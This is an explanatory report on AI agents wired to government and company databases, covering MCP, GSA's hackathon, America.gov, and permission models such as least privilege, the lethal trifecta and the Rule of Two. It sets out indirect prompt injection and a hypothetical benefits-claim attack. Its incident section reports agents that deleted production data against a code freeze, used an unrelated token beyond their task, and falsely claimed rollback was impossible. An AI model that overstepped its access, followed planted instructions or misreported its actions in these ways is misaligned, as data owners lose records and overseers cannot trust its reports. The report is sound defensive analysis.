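# AI Agents with Access to Federal Databases and Company Systems: Risks, Incidents and Permission Models

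## How AI agents are connected to government and company systems

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing actions as it goes and carrying them out through software tools. Besides answering questions with text, as a plain chatbot does, it can look up a record, fill in a form or change a database entry. Government agencies and companies are now connecting agents to their back-ends, the databases and internal services that run behind a website, out of visitors' direct reach. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA, the agency that runs shared services for the rest of the government) is holding a hackathon for government staff from September to December 2026. The White House also launched America.gov, a chatbot portal, on September 29, 2026.

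Federal documents from this autumn often use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". An executive order of September 29 required the executive branch to use the new name but kept the existing legal definition, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*. An "SI agent" in a GSA notice is therefore an ordinary AI agent.

### One request, from sentence to database

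AI agents, like other programs, reach back-end systems through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. An agent's model also needs to be told which requests exist and what each one is for. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications find and call outside data sources and tools, provides this information. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google have since adopted it, according to *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, a report by Mendoza, Aronson and other fellows of the US Digital Corps, GSA's program for early-career technologists.

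In one request from their pilot, a user asks Claude Desktop what share of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. Claude Desktop is a chat application with a built-in MCP client, the software that communicates with MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The pilot's server has a tool that fetches data from CDC PLACES, a public dataset of local health statistics from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which contains the answer. The model matches the question to that tool's description and writes a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and specifies the year (2018), the measure (dentist visits) and the geographic level (county).

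At this point the model has only produced text, which cannot query a database by itself. The client passes the call to the server, the server translates it into a query in the API's own format, and the API runs the query against the dataset. The resulting number returns to the conversation by the same path, and the model uses it in its reply to the user. Mendoza and colleagues point out that from the server onwards, the system works like any standard API call. Someone who monitors only the API's traffic may therefore be unable to tell that the call came from a language model.

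The model decides which tool to call and what inputs to give it, then interprets the result. It also reads outside text, both in tool descriptions and in returned data. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

### Where the credential sits and who checks it

CDC PLACES is open data, so access control hardly matters there. A back-end that holds private records requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the caller is authorized. In most setups the model never needs to be given the credential.

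The installation notes in Glama's *data.gov MCP server*, a third-party listing for a server with read-only access to federal APIs, illustrate a common arrangement. A company that builds its agent in Microsoft Copilot Studio gives the platform an API key. Copilot Studio sends the key in the header of its requests to the MCP server, which checks it. The server's operator stores the server's own secrets as protected settings on the host machine, away from the source code. The server calls the federal APIs through the data.gov gateway, which makes a separate check. The API then usually logs in to the database under its own account.

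These checks apply to the calling program, not necessarily to the person who typed the prompt, so it matters a great deal whose credential the server presents.

An MCP server can connect to a back-end system with the user's own credential or with a shared service account, a login that belongs to the application. The user's credential is usually an OAuth token, which lets a program act on the user's account within stated limits and without the password. The back-end then applies the limits on that user's account and logs the action under the user's name. With a service account, every user's requests reach the back-end under the same login. For example, an agent that answers questions about health insurance can fetch only one enrollee's records with that enrollee's token, but it can fetch anyone's with a service account that covers the whole enrollment database. The MCP server or the surrounding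 application must then prevent the agent from giving a user someone else's records. Service accounts are still popular because a developer sets one up once and doesn't need to ask each user for consent.

Permissions can also be divided into read access, which lets the caller retrieve data, and write access, which lets it add, change or delete data. A mistaken read can give the user a wrong answer or expose someone's private details, while a mistaken write stays in the system after the conversation ends, where other people and programs will rely on it. A developer can issue a credential that allows reading but not writing, and the data.gov server is described as read-only.

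### The GSA hackathon

GSA's hackathon covers access ranging from open data to write permissions. According to GSA's *Model Context Protocol Server and AI Agent Government Hackathon*, any federal, state, local, territorial or tribal government employee with a .gov or .mil address could enter, and entrants had to build an MCP server for their own agency. Databricks, OpenAI and IBM are industry partners. Training started on September 23, 2026, the hackathon began on October 19, and submissions were due on November 23. The closing ceremony is on December 16, so the results are not yet available. GSA estimated that each participant would spend about 40 hours on the work, half of it on evaluation and improvements.

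Teams chose among three kinds of project, and GSA made a demonstration video for each:

- **Dataset access.** The agent queries an open government dataset. In the demonstration, a chatbot searches a database of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).
- **Service "read".** The agent retrieves information from a government service. Here the chatbot pulls customer data for people enrolled in Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programs for, broadly, older people and people on low incomes.
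- **Service "write".** The agent submits information to a government service. The chatbot files a disability claim with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

Errors in these projects cause different kinds of harm, even though the code may look similar. An incorrect grant total misinforms one reader, while looking up the wrong enrollee discloses a stranger's details. An incorrect claim puts a false statement in a veteran's file, and the veteran may be held responsible for it.

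None of this can happen through the hackathon for now, because GSA restricted it to sandboxes (isolated environments where software can run without touching live systems) and public data. The servers are prototypes, and GSA will not deploy them publicly. Enrollment records are not public, so a "read" project like the Medicare one has to use test records to comply. The videos show that the connection is technically possible, but not that an agent with real enrollee data would access only the right person's file.

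GSA clearly hopes the prototypes will be developed further. It tells participants that a prototype can become "a foundation for future development", and it scheduled a session for December 2 on moving from pilot to production. Policy also supports the VA example. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Veterans’ Access to Benefits and Employment Opportunities* (2026) describes a separate order that requires the Secretaries of War and of Veterans Affairs to build digital tools, using "secure artificial intelligence" among other means, to streamline veterans' applications for benefits.

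Security is a small part of the rules. Teams must write up their security considerations, and the schedule included a two-hour session on MCP server governance. But the judges score technical quality, innovation, mission alignment and presentation. The detailed criteria for technical quality cover readable code, reliable performance and good MCP design, and don't mention access control. That is reasonable for a sandbox, but it means a high score is little evidence that a server is fit for live records.

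One of GSA's design criteria is that a tool should match a user's goal, such as filing a claim, and GSA marks down tools that merely wrap a single API request. This is sound advice, because models choose more reliably among a few clearly named tools. But it also means one tool call can set off several back-end operations, while a person who approves the call sees only its name and inputs.

### What the 95 percent figure measures

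The best evidence that MCP helps with government data comes from the Digital Corps pilot. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) announced it on May 18, 2026, in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*, and wrote that MCP servers had improved retrieval accuracy "by 95%". That wording is wrong, because accuracy rose from 18% to 95%, a gain of 77 percentage points, according to the report itself. A 95% improvement on 18% would have brought accuracy to only about 35%.

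The fellows wrote a set of questions with specific numerical answers about two public datasets, CDC PLACES and USAspending, the government's database of federal spending. Without any special connection to the data, ChatGPT and Gemini answered none of the USAspending questions correctly and 2.1% of the CDC PLACES questions. Better prompts barely helped, and when the fellows asked the models to write API queries, only 17% of the queries were valid. When the fellows gave them simulated API responses that contained the right number, the models found it every time. The difficulty was therefore in retrieving the data, the step that MCP servers address. With a server for each dataset, accuracy reached 95%.

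Part of the contrast between 0% and 95%, which FedScoop repeated, could come from a change of model. The low scores belong to ChatGPT and Gemini, while Mendoza and colleagues ran their MCP tests in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4. The report's own comparison, from 18%, is safer to cite. The tests also appear to date from around the summer of 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the baseline scores are probably out of date. The causes of the failures may be less dated. Many federal websites load their data through scripts that AI systems read poorly, and the documentation for a single dataset can be spread over several sites.

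The 95% figure is the share of questions, from a limited panel, for which the model returned the right value from open data. The fellows checked answers by hand and accepted a correct answer even when the model had used a tool they had not intended. The figure does not cover private records, write access or resistance to attack, which matter more for agents with real access.

The pilot also found that models with access to an MCP server were more likely to attempt an answer, even when the right tool or data did not exist. In preliminary trials without MCP, ChatGPT declined to answer 22% of the retrieval questions and Gemini declined 80%. With a server, models declined in only 3.4% of trials. Mendoza and colleagues regard a refusal as better than a wrong answer and suggest guardrails that point users to documentation instead. With a write tool, the same tendency could lead a model to submit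 something it should not.

The fellows argue for going ahead anyway because the public already gets federal data through chatbots, whether or not the chatbots handle it well. ChatGPT sent 12 million visits to federal websites in August 2025, and outsiders had already built unofficial MCP servers for Census and USAspending data. The fellows want agencies to publish their own servers and list them in a central registry, which could require accuracy tests and security checks before admitting a server. They leave open who would be responsible for a server that gives wrong data or has a security hole.

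At least one federal body, the Government Publishing Office (GPO), already has a server open to the public. The server, announced as a public preview in GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, connects language models to GovInfo, the office's online collection of official federal documents. In GSA's terms, this is dataset access, the mildest kind.

### America.gov and Executive Order 14432

America.gov offers the public an AI chatbot. At the launch, President Trump signed an order that requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*. The chatbot, built with Google as technology partner, draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility. It accepts voice input and PDF uploads, but at launch it only provided information,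 and forms, applications and renewals were to follow from 2027, according to Oberoi (2026) in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*. On November 5, FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) still described the site as mainly a switchboard that answers questions and links to the relevant agency, so it barely meets this section's definition of an agent so far.

Passports are the first service due to change that. Mary Bati, chief information officer of the National Design Studio, the White House office behind the site, said in an interview that online applications would start to go live in December 2026 and reach the "vast majority of Americans" by the end of 2027. Dille (2026), in *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants*, reported the plan for a pilot on November 13. As of December 5, no press report has confirmed that the pilot is open. According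 to FedScoop, Bati said that the State Department hosts the back end and decides on the passports, and that America.gov is a "doorway" to it.

The legal basis is Executive Order 14432, "Streamlining Access to Government Services Through America.gov". It covers services with more than 100,000 users a year but excludes the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), a section-by-section blog post on the order. The order rules out "a centralized Federal system of records concerning the American people", which implies that records stay with the agencies that hold them now. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies, has 90 days to issue an implementation memo, which means by December 28, 2026 if counted from the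 signing. Until then, much of the practical detail is open.

The order also makes Login.gov the sign-in for America.gov. Login.gov is GSA's shared account system for the public, and one account works at more than 50 federal and state agencies, according to Login.gov's *Program Roadmap (Interim)* (2026). On August 31, a month before the launch, OMB issued memorandum M-26-18, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026), which directed agencies to adopt Login.gov. The memorandum distinguishes authentication, which confirms that the person signing in controls the account, from identity verification, which confirms that the account belongs to the real person it names. Agencies must offer Login.gov for authentication on public-facing websites where individuals sign in for themselves, unless the agency head certifies that operational requirements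 prevent it. They must also use it for identity verification, unless they find that it does not suit a particular service.

Despite the phrase "universal sign-on," the mandate lets agencies keep other providers for groups that Login.gov serves poorly or that already rely on another sign-in. Nextgov/FCW's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (2026) gives ID.me and CLEAR as examples of such providers. Medicare's website already lets users choose their sign-in provider.

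At the launch, Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, stressed that users need not log in and that the site does not track them. Bureaucracy Times contrasts this with the order, whose opening section describes a place where people sign in. Both can be true, because people can ask general questions anonymously but must identify themselves to enroll in Medicare. The blog's more serious concerns are that one credential could come to open records at many agencies, and that the order does not address what logs the credential leaves behind. The concern about logs stands, but the first is somewhat overstated, because a sign-in only identifies the person, and each agency's own system still decides which records that person may open. Even so, a stolen or misused Login.gov account would reach further as more services accept it.

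Vought's memo covers three groups of website users: individuals acting for themselves, organizations and their representatives, and individuals acting for someone else. Software that a person sends to file a form does not fit well into any of these groups. The America.gov plan, as Bati describes it, avoids this problem at first because the person signs in and then uses the service. The problem arises when the chatbot or an outside agent continues alone after the sign-in.

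GSA expects MCP servers to let staff and the public query government data in plain language and use services without specialist knowledge. For Login.gov, it claims less duplicate spending, stronger fraud protection and easier access. Bati told her interviewer that the best measure of America.gov would be the hours it saves Americans at home, but no such figure exists yet. Some former officials doubt that a portal is enough. Robles (2026) reported in *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* that they want changes to the systems that determine eligibility and enroll people in benefits. If they are right, the portal may save people little time until those slower systems also change.

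### A company's version

Companies use the same chain for customer records. For example, when a customer asks an online shop's support assistant why a refund has not arrived, the model calls an order-lookup tool, and the MCP server queries the customer database. A second tool might issue the refund. In GSA's terms, the lookup is a service "read" and the refund is a service "write". The shop has no reason to keep the assistant in a sandbox, since it is useful only with live orders. The assistant will often run on a service account because shoppers have no logins in the company's internal database. Customers can get a quick answer at any hour without a clerk looking up the order.

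In *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025), Google claims that its commercial connector gives agents one standard way to use the many public datasets in its Data Commons collection. It also claims that real statistics will help reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The Digital Corps results make the gain in accuracy believable. Anyone may see Google's public statistics, but the shop's assistant must also confirm, before each lookup, that the order belongs to the customer who is asking.

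## Security theory on agents that hold valid access

An online shop's AI assistant can log in properly, send a valid query and still show one customer another customer's order. Saltzer and Schroeder described this kind of failure in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They defined use as unauthorized when it goes against the wishes of whoever controls the information, so a disclosure can be unauthorized even if it passes every technical check. They also warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system.

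### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The same paper is the standard source for least privilege, the rule that every program and user should hold only the permissions the job requires. The rule limits how much a mistake or an attacker can reach, but it doesn't prevent mistakes.

Agents make the rule harder to follow because developers have to set permissions before they know which steps the agent will choose. As a result, according to *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), companies usually give an agent every tool its role might need and leave them all switched on for every task. Noyan proposes granting permissions separately for each task.

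Even a short list of permissions can be too coarse. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but a renewal is a contract, and nobody assigned the agent to sign contracts. An employee would recognize a new commitment and ask someone, while conventional software would stop because the renewal fell outside its rules. A spending limit doesn't prevent this, since the payment system may not distinguish an approved invoice from a new commitment.

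A program can also misuse a permission it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. To let the compiler collect usage statistics, staff gave it permission to write files in its own system directory, which also held the billing file. One customer entered the billing file's name as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

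The compiler was a confused deputy because it held authority from both the customer and Tymshare and could not indicate which it was using for a given request. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output had been correct until staff added the new permission.

The obvious patches didn't work well. A check for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and a ban on the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and grants access to it. A customer supplies a ticket for the output file instead of typing a name, so a customer with no ticket for the billing file can't direct anything to it.

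An agent on a service account is much like the compiler in Hardy's confused deputy example, since it acts with the application's authority while the user chooses the record. An agent that uses the user's own OAuth token is closer to Hardy's solution. But even with that token, the request may have been planted in a document the agent opened, rather than made by the user or the developer.

### How a document can give orders

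*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that mixes trusted and untrusted material in an agent's input. The runtime, the software around the model, keeps a list of messages that starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request. It adds the result of each tool call to the end and passes the whole list back to the model. After a few rounds, the list may also hold a web page and a stranger's email. All four agents in the study mixed material in this way.

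The model receives the list as one sequence of tokens, the text fragments it processes. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models can't reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight to give it. Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they may also follow an instruction in an email.

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022. He took it from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, but language models have no equally firm way to separate instructions from other text. According to AI Engineer's history of the subject, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt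 injection in 2023, using material that applications retrieved for the model. The attacker needs no account on the system, only a way to put text where the agent will read it.

Developers can tell a model to ignore instructions in documents, but Pirch and colleagues regard this as a suggestion, because only the model applies it and later text can override it. Vendors also sell filters that they say catch, for example, 95% of attacks. Willison considers that a failing grade in security, since there are endless ways to phrase a malicious instruction. His later post, *New prompt injection papers* (2025), describes a study in which 14 researchers broke 12 published defenses, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

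### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Even if developers can't reliably stop an agent from following planted text, they can limit what it can do afterwards. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for one especially bad outcome, the theft of private data. An agent is exposed if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker can then plant instructions in the content for the agent to fetch the data and send it out.

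Each of these abilities is ordinary. MCP lets users add tools from different suppliers to one agent, so they can easily combine the abilities by accident. The outside connection may also be easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as an outside connection, and even a link that the agent offers the user to click.

An agent that can change records may do harm without leaking anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in a session:

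- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (add, alter or delete something) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not run on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must provide some other reliable check.

Meta borrowed the format from the developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates their rule to 2019. It allows at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Browser developers have an easier choice, because users don't care which programming language the developers give up. With an agent, users usually want each of the three properties.

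### A benefits claim as a test case

Suppose a benefits agency builds an agent that reads letters uploaded by claimants, looks up benefits records through a service account and submits forms that change a claim. An attacker with a valid claimant login uploads a letter with instructions hidden in it. The agent follows them, using the service account's valid login to open another person's record and copy details into a form on the attacker's claim, where the attacker can read them. The instructions could instead make the agent change the bank account that receives the other person's payments.

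The copied details are a clear example of the trifecta, but the changed bank account is not, because no private data has to leave the agency. If claimants could never see what the agent writes, the agent might pass Willison's test and still redirect payments. It would fail Meta's test because it would still have all three of Meta's properties.

The agency could have a clerk read the letters instead of the agent and enter the relevant facts. That blocks the attacker's easiest way in, but it gives up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The benefits record itself may still contain untrusted text, such as a statement that a claimant wrote years ago. Even when none of the input is malicious, the agent can open the record of a different person with the same name or enter the wrong date. Meta says its rule doesn't protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

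Without the record lookup, the agent has little to leak beyond the letter, but it can still submit a false form. Willison raised this objection to Meta's diagram, which originally labeled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". By that definition, a live benefits system is sensitive, so an agent that can submit forms to it still has property B, even if it can't read any records. To remove B completely, the agency would have to send the forms to a sandbox like the ones in GSA's hackathon, but then the forms wouldn't help claimants.

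The most practical choice is probably to remove the agent's ability to submit the form, so that it writes a draft and a caseworker sends it. The planted text can still distort the draft, and the caseworker may approve it without reading closely, a failure that Meta acknowledges. The agent has also read the record by then. OpenAI describes a similar agent that drafts replies to customers, and warns that approving the outgoing message doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive data or prevent disclosure by another route. In the benefits case, that route could be the chat window, because an agent that answers the person who uploaded the letter is communicating externally even if it never submits a form.

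The agency could instead use the uploader's own token to limit the lookup to that person's record. The attacker could then no longer reach anyone else's file by uploading a letter, although an honest claimant who uploads a letter from a dishonest third party would still be at risk. This is a large improvement, but the agent still has the same three properties. Both tests consider only which abilities an agent has, not how far they extend, so an agent with access to one person's record gets the same result as an agent with access to the whole database. Meta therefore presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege.

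### Two gaps in least privilege

Meta states the rule for one agent in one session. The agency could meet the wording of the rule by splitting the work among an agent that summarizes letters, another that looks up records and another that submits forms. If each passes its output to the next, instructions planted in a letter may still reach the later agents.

Security teams usually review permissions one at a time. Discussing least privilege in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) identifies two kinds of risk that such a review can miss.

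An agent may act as a gatekeeper, with no access to sensitive data but the power to approve someone else's access. A benefits agency might let an agent handle caseworkers' requests to open restricted files. The agent can't read the files, so it looks harmless in a list of who can read what, but anyone who can influence it can get a file opened. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated part of this problem. They wrote that to find out whether a person could access a file, one must also check whether that person can change the file's access rules, and then who can change the rules about changing them. The failure to account for gatekeeping therefore lies more in how organizations apply least privilege than in the original theory.

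Composition occurs when several agents together reach something that none of them can reach alone. One agent's output may trigger another's action, and each permission in the chain can look reasonable on its own.

Parisel turns these ideas into a test a security team could run on its own permissions. The team arranges its resources in a tree, like an organization chart. If the branches of two actions meet D levels below the top, the distance between the actions is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering meet one level down, which gives 1/8, and a factor of 1.75 raises this to about 0.22. Two highly sensitive resources that meet only at the top are 0.875 apart.

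The team then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read, or if the two can message each other directly. It keeps an arrow only if the two agents' permissions are far enough apart to meet a threshold the organization sets. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. Least autonomy requires that no agent's effective autonomy span more than a fixed distance, that the organization has approved every arrow, and that there is no "collusion". Parisel defines collusion as one agent influencing another while either controls the other's access, or linked agents reaching areas the organization wants to keep apart. The definition does not require intent.

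In one of Parisel's cases, an agent requests the release of a file and also writes the evidence that a second agent uses to decide whether to release it. Each agent's effective autonomy spans about 0.22, well under the limit of 0.5. The test still flags the pair because the requester can shape the decision that gives it access. The benefits agency would have the same problem if its letter-reading agent wrote the summary that the gatekeeping agent relied on.

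The company in these calculations is invented, and Parisel leaves measuring the precision of the warnings to future work. The distance between reading a record and deleting it is also zero, because both happen in the same place, which is a problem for anyone worried about write access. The test works only if someone has correctly mapped every resource and approval path. For now, Parisel's questions about who can approve access and who can influence the approver are more useful than the numbers.

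### Combining records across agencies

Parisel writes about companies, but the collusion test for areas that should stay separate also fits government records well. An agent with read access to several agencies' systems could assemble a person's file on request, even without the centralized system of records that the America.gov order rules out.

Suppose one agency withholds the address of a woman who has left a violent partner, while another keeps her address for routine mail. An agent that can query both systems could match the records by name and date of birth and give the address to someone who was allowed to see only the first agency's file. Each agency may have had a good reason to give the agent access. The agent could also mistakenly match the records of two people, and one of them might lose a benefit because of the other's income.

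A complete ban on combining records would also have drawbacks, because claimants benefit when an agency can confirm their eligibility without making them resend documents. Under Parisel's method, the organization decides which areas must stay apart, but no single federal agency's security team can decide this for the other agencies.

### A tool that outsiders fool or an insider that errs

The trifecta and the Rule of Two treat the agent mainly as a tool that an outsider can manipulate. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella takes a broader view, arguing that organizations should treat AI models like powerful employees, who may make mistakes or be compromised even if they mean no harm.

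If the danger is an outsider, defenses focus on keeping the attacker's text from causing harm. The benefits agency would screen letters, keep untrusted text away from sensitive systems, or cut the connection through which data could leave. It would have little reason to worry about an agent that reads only trusted material.

An agent that is an insider still needs limits. No attacker was involved when OpenAI's invoice agent attempted the renewal. OpenAI's guide therefore recommends controls that hold when an agent is "mistaken or misaligned", where "misaligned" means pursuing something its operator didn't intend. Nadella wants those controls outside the model, where the model can't bypass them. He also calls for tamper-proof records of every meaningful action and an authorized person who can stop a model mid-task. At the benefits agency, the database itself would refuse lookups outside the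 current claim, and the agency would keep a log that the agent can't edit.

Nadella also doubts that it is enough for models to supervise each other. He recommends using them to test one another, but warns that having one opaque model watch another creates "nested black boxes". He insists that developers keep a model's written reasoning visible, although he doesn't consider it dependable evidence of what the model is doing. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this kind of control because it sells software for building and managing agents, but the argument is sound and academic work supports it. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, whose every action the system must check. In all four agents they studied, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input, so an attacker who took over the input-processing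 code could bypass the access controls.

The comparison with employees has limits. A clerk who opens a claimant's letter knows it didn't come from the supervisor, but a model may not make that distinction. Employees also have jobs and reputations to lose. Willison would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser because abuse would have social consequences for the friend, but he points out that nobody can hold an AI system accountable that way. An agency may also run thousands of copies of one model, and a letter that fools one copy will probably fool many others.

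The insider view is the better starting point for live records because it covers both unintentional errors and successful attacks. But it is less specific than Meta's rule, under which a developer chooses which ability to remove. Treating an agent like an insider could justify almost any amount of control.

### Possible failures and actual rates

None of these arguments includes a failure rate. Hardy describes a single incident. Willison's statement that there is a "very good chance" a model will obey planted text is a judgment from experience, and he adds that models don't behave the same way every time. Parisel's test identifies arrangements that deserve a review, whether or not anyone exploits them.

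To decide between the agent and a clerk, the benefits agency would need to know how many letters contain planted instructions, how often its model follows them, and how often the model and the clerk each make errors on honest claims. Experiments can measure how often a particular attack succeeds against a particular model. The number of hostile letters can't be determined by analyzing permissions, because it depends on how many people want to attack the agency and what they could gain.

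## Case reports of agents that damaged systems they were allowed to use

AI agents have destroyed live data while working on tasks their users gave them, with no attacker involved. The best-documented cases come from software companies, where coding agents (agents that write and run code) often have logins to live systems. Government agencies use the same kinds of credentials, APIs and backups.

### Replit, July 2025

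Replit sells an online service in which an AI agent builds an application from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a business network for software founders, tried it in a 12-day experiment, NDTV reported. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent had also been told to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). During the freeze, it ran commands that deleted the production database, the live database that users depend on.

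The agent already held production credentials because its development work shared a database with the live site, according to Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They add that its task seemed to need a database change, despite the standing rule against changes. The deletion destroyed records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to an AI Incident Database entry cited in *SNARE* (2026), a study of overeager coding agents.

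The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and wrote that "the rollback did work" in a post that LatestLY reproduced.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. According to Fortune (2025), he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes without risking live code. He also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem.

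Separating the databases is probably the most important of these changes. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline as a software project under a code freeze and asked current models to fix a bug in it. The models wiped production records in about half of the sessions in which the project's automated tests ran on the production database, and in none of the 15 sessions in which the tests ran on a temporary one. The researchers had no access to Replit's logs and used the bug fix as a stand-in for the original task, but the result supports the explanation that the shared database made the deletion possible.

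### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

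The agent came across a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It did this with an API token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete storage. A single API call deleted the production database, and Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took 9 seconds.

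Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The data was restored about two days after the deletion. According to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Crane wrote the post before the recovery, so its description of three months of lost bookings was accurate only for that weekend.

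Railway disputes parts of Crane's account. Crane wrote that customers could not limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit tokens to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the setup process made the broadest token the easiest to create. Crane may still be right about operations, because apart from OAuth, the options Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, not what it can do there. A token limited to the production environment and created to manage domains might still have been able to delete production storage. Abdelwahab also says the backups only looked unavailable on Railway's dashboard, and the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

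Railway knew before the incident that deletions through its API were permanent, whereas users had 48 hours to undo deletions made in the dashboard. Its documentation described the API deletions as permanent, and an employee explained the difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume that another customer had lost on April 13. After the PocketOS deletion, the company extended the 48-hour window to the API, and in its release notes Railway (2026) attributes this change to the incident. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

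Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server instead, and argues that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". But an agent that can also run commands on a developer's computer isn't confined to those tools. If it finds a powerful token there, as the PocketOS agent did, it can call the API directly. Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

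Both agents later wrote explanations that newspapers quoted widely. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation, which may not be what caused the action, so Crane may be wrong to treat this text as a confession. Replit's agent was also wrong about the rollback, though the PocketOS agent's explanation at least fits the other facts.

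### Amazon's disputed outages

In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an agent had caused an outage the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and it determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment".

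Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

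The two accounts partly agree. Amazon calls Kiro's involvement a coincidence but doesn't deny it, and its explanation depends on someone having too much access. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The accounts differ more sharply on a second incident. According to The Decoder, several employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon agent, Q Developer, had also caused an outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

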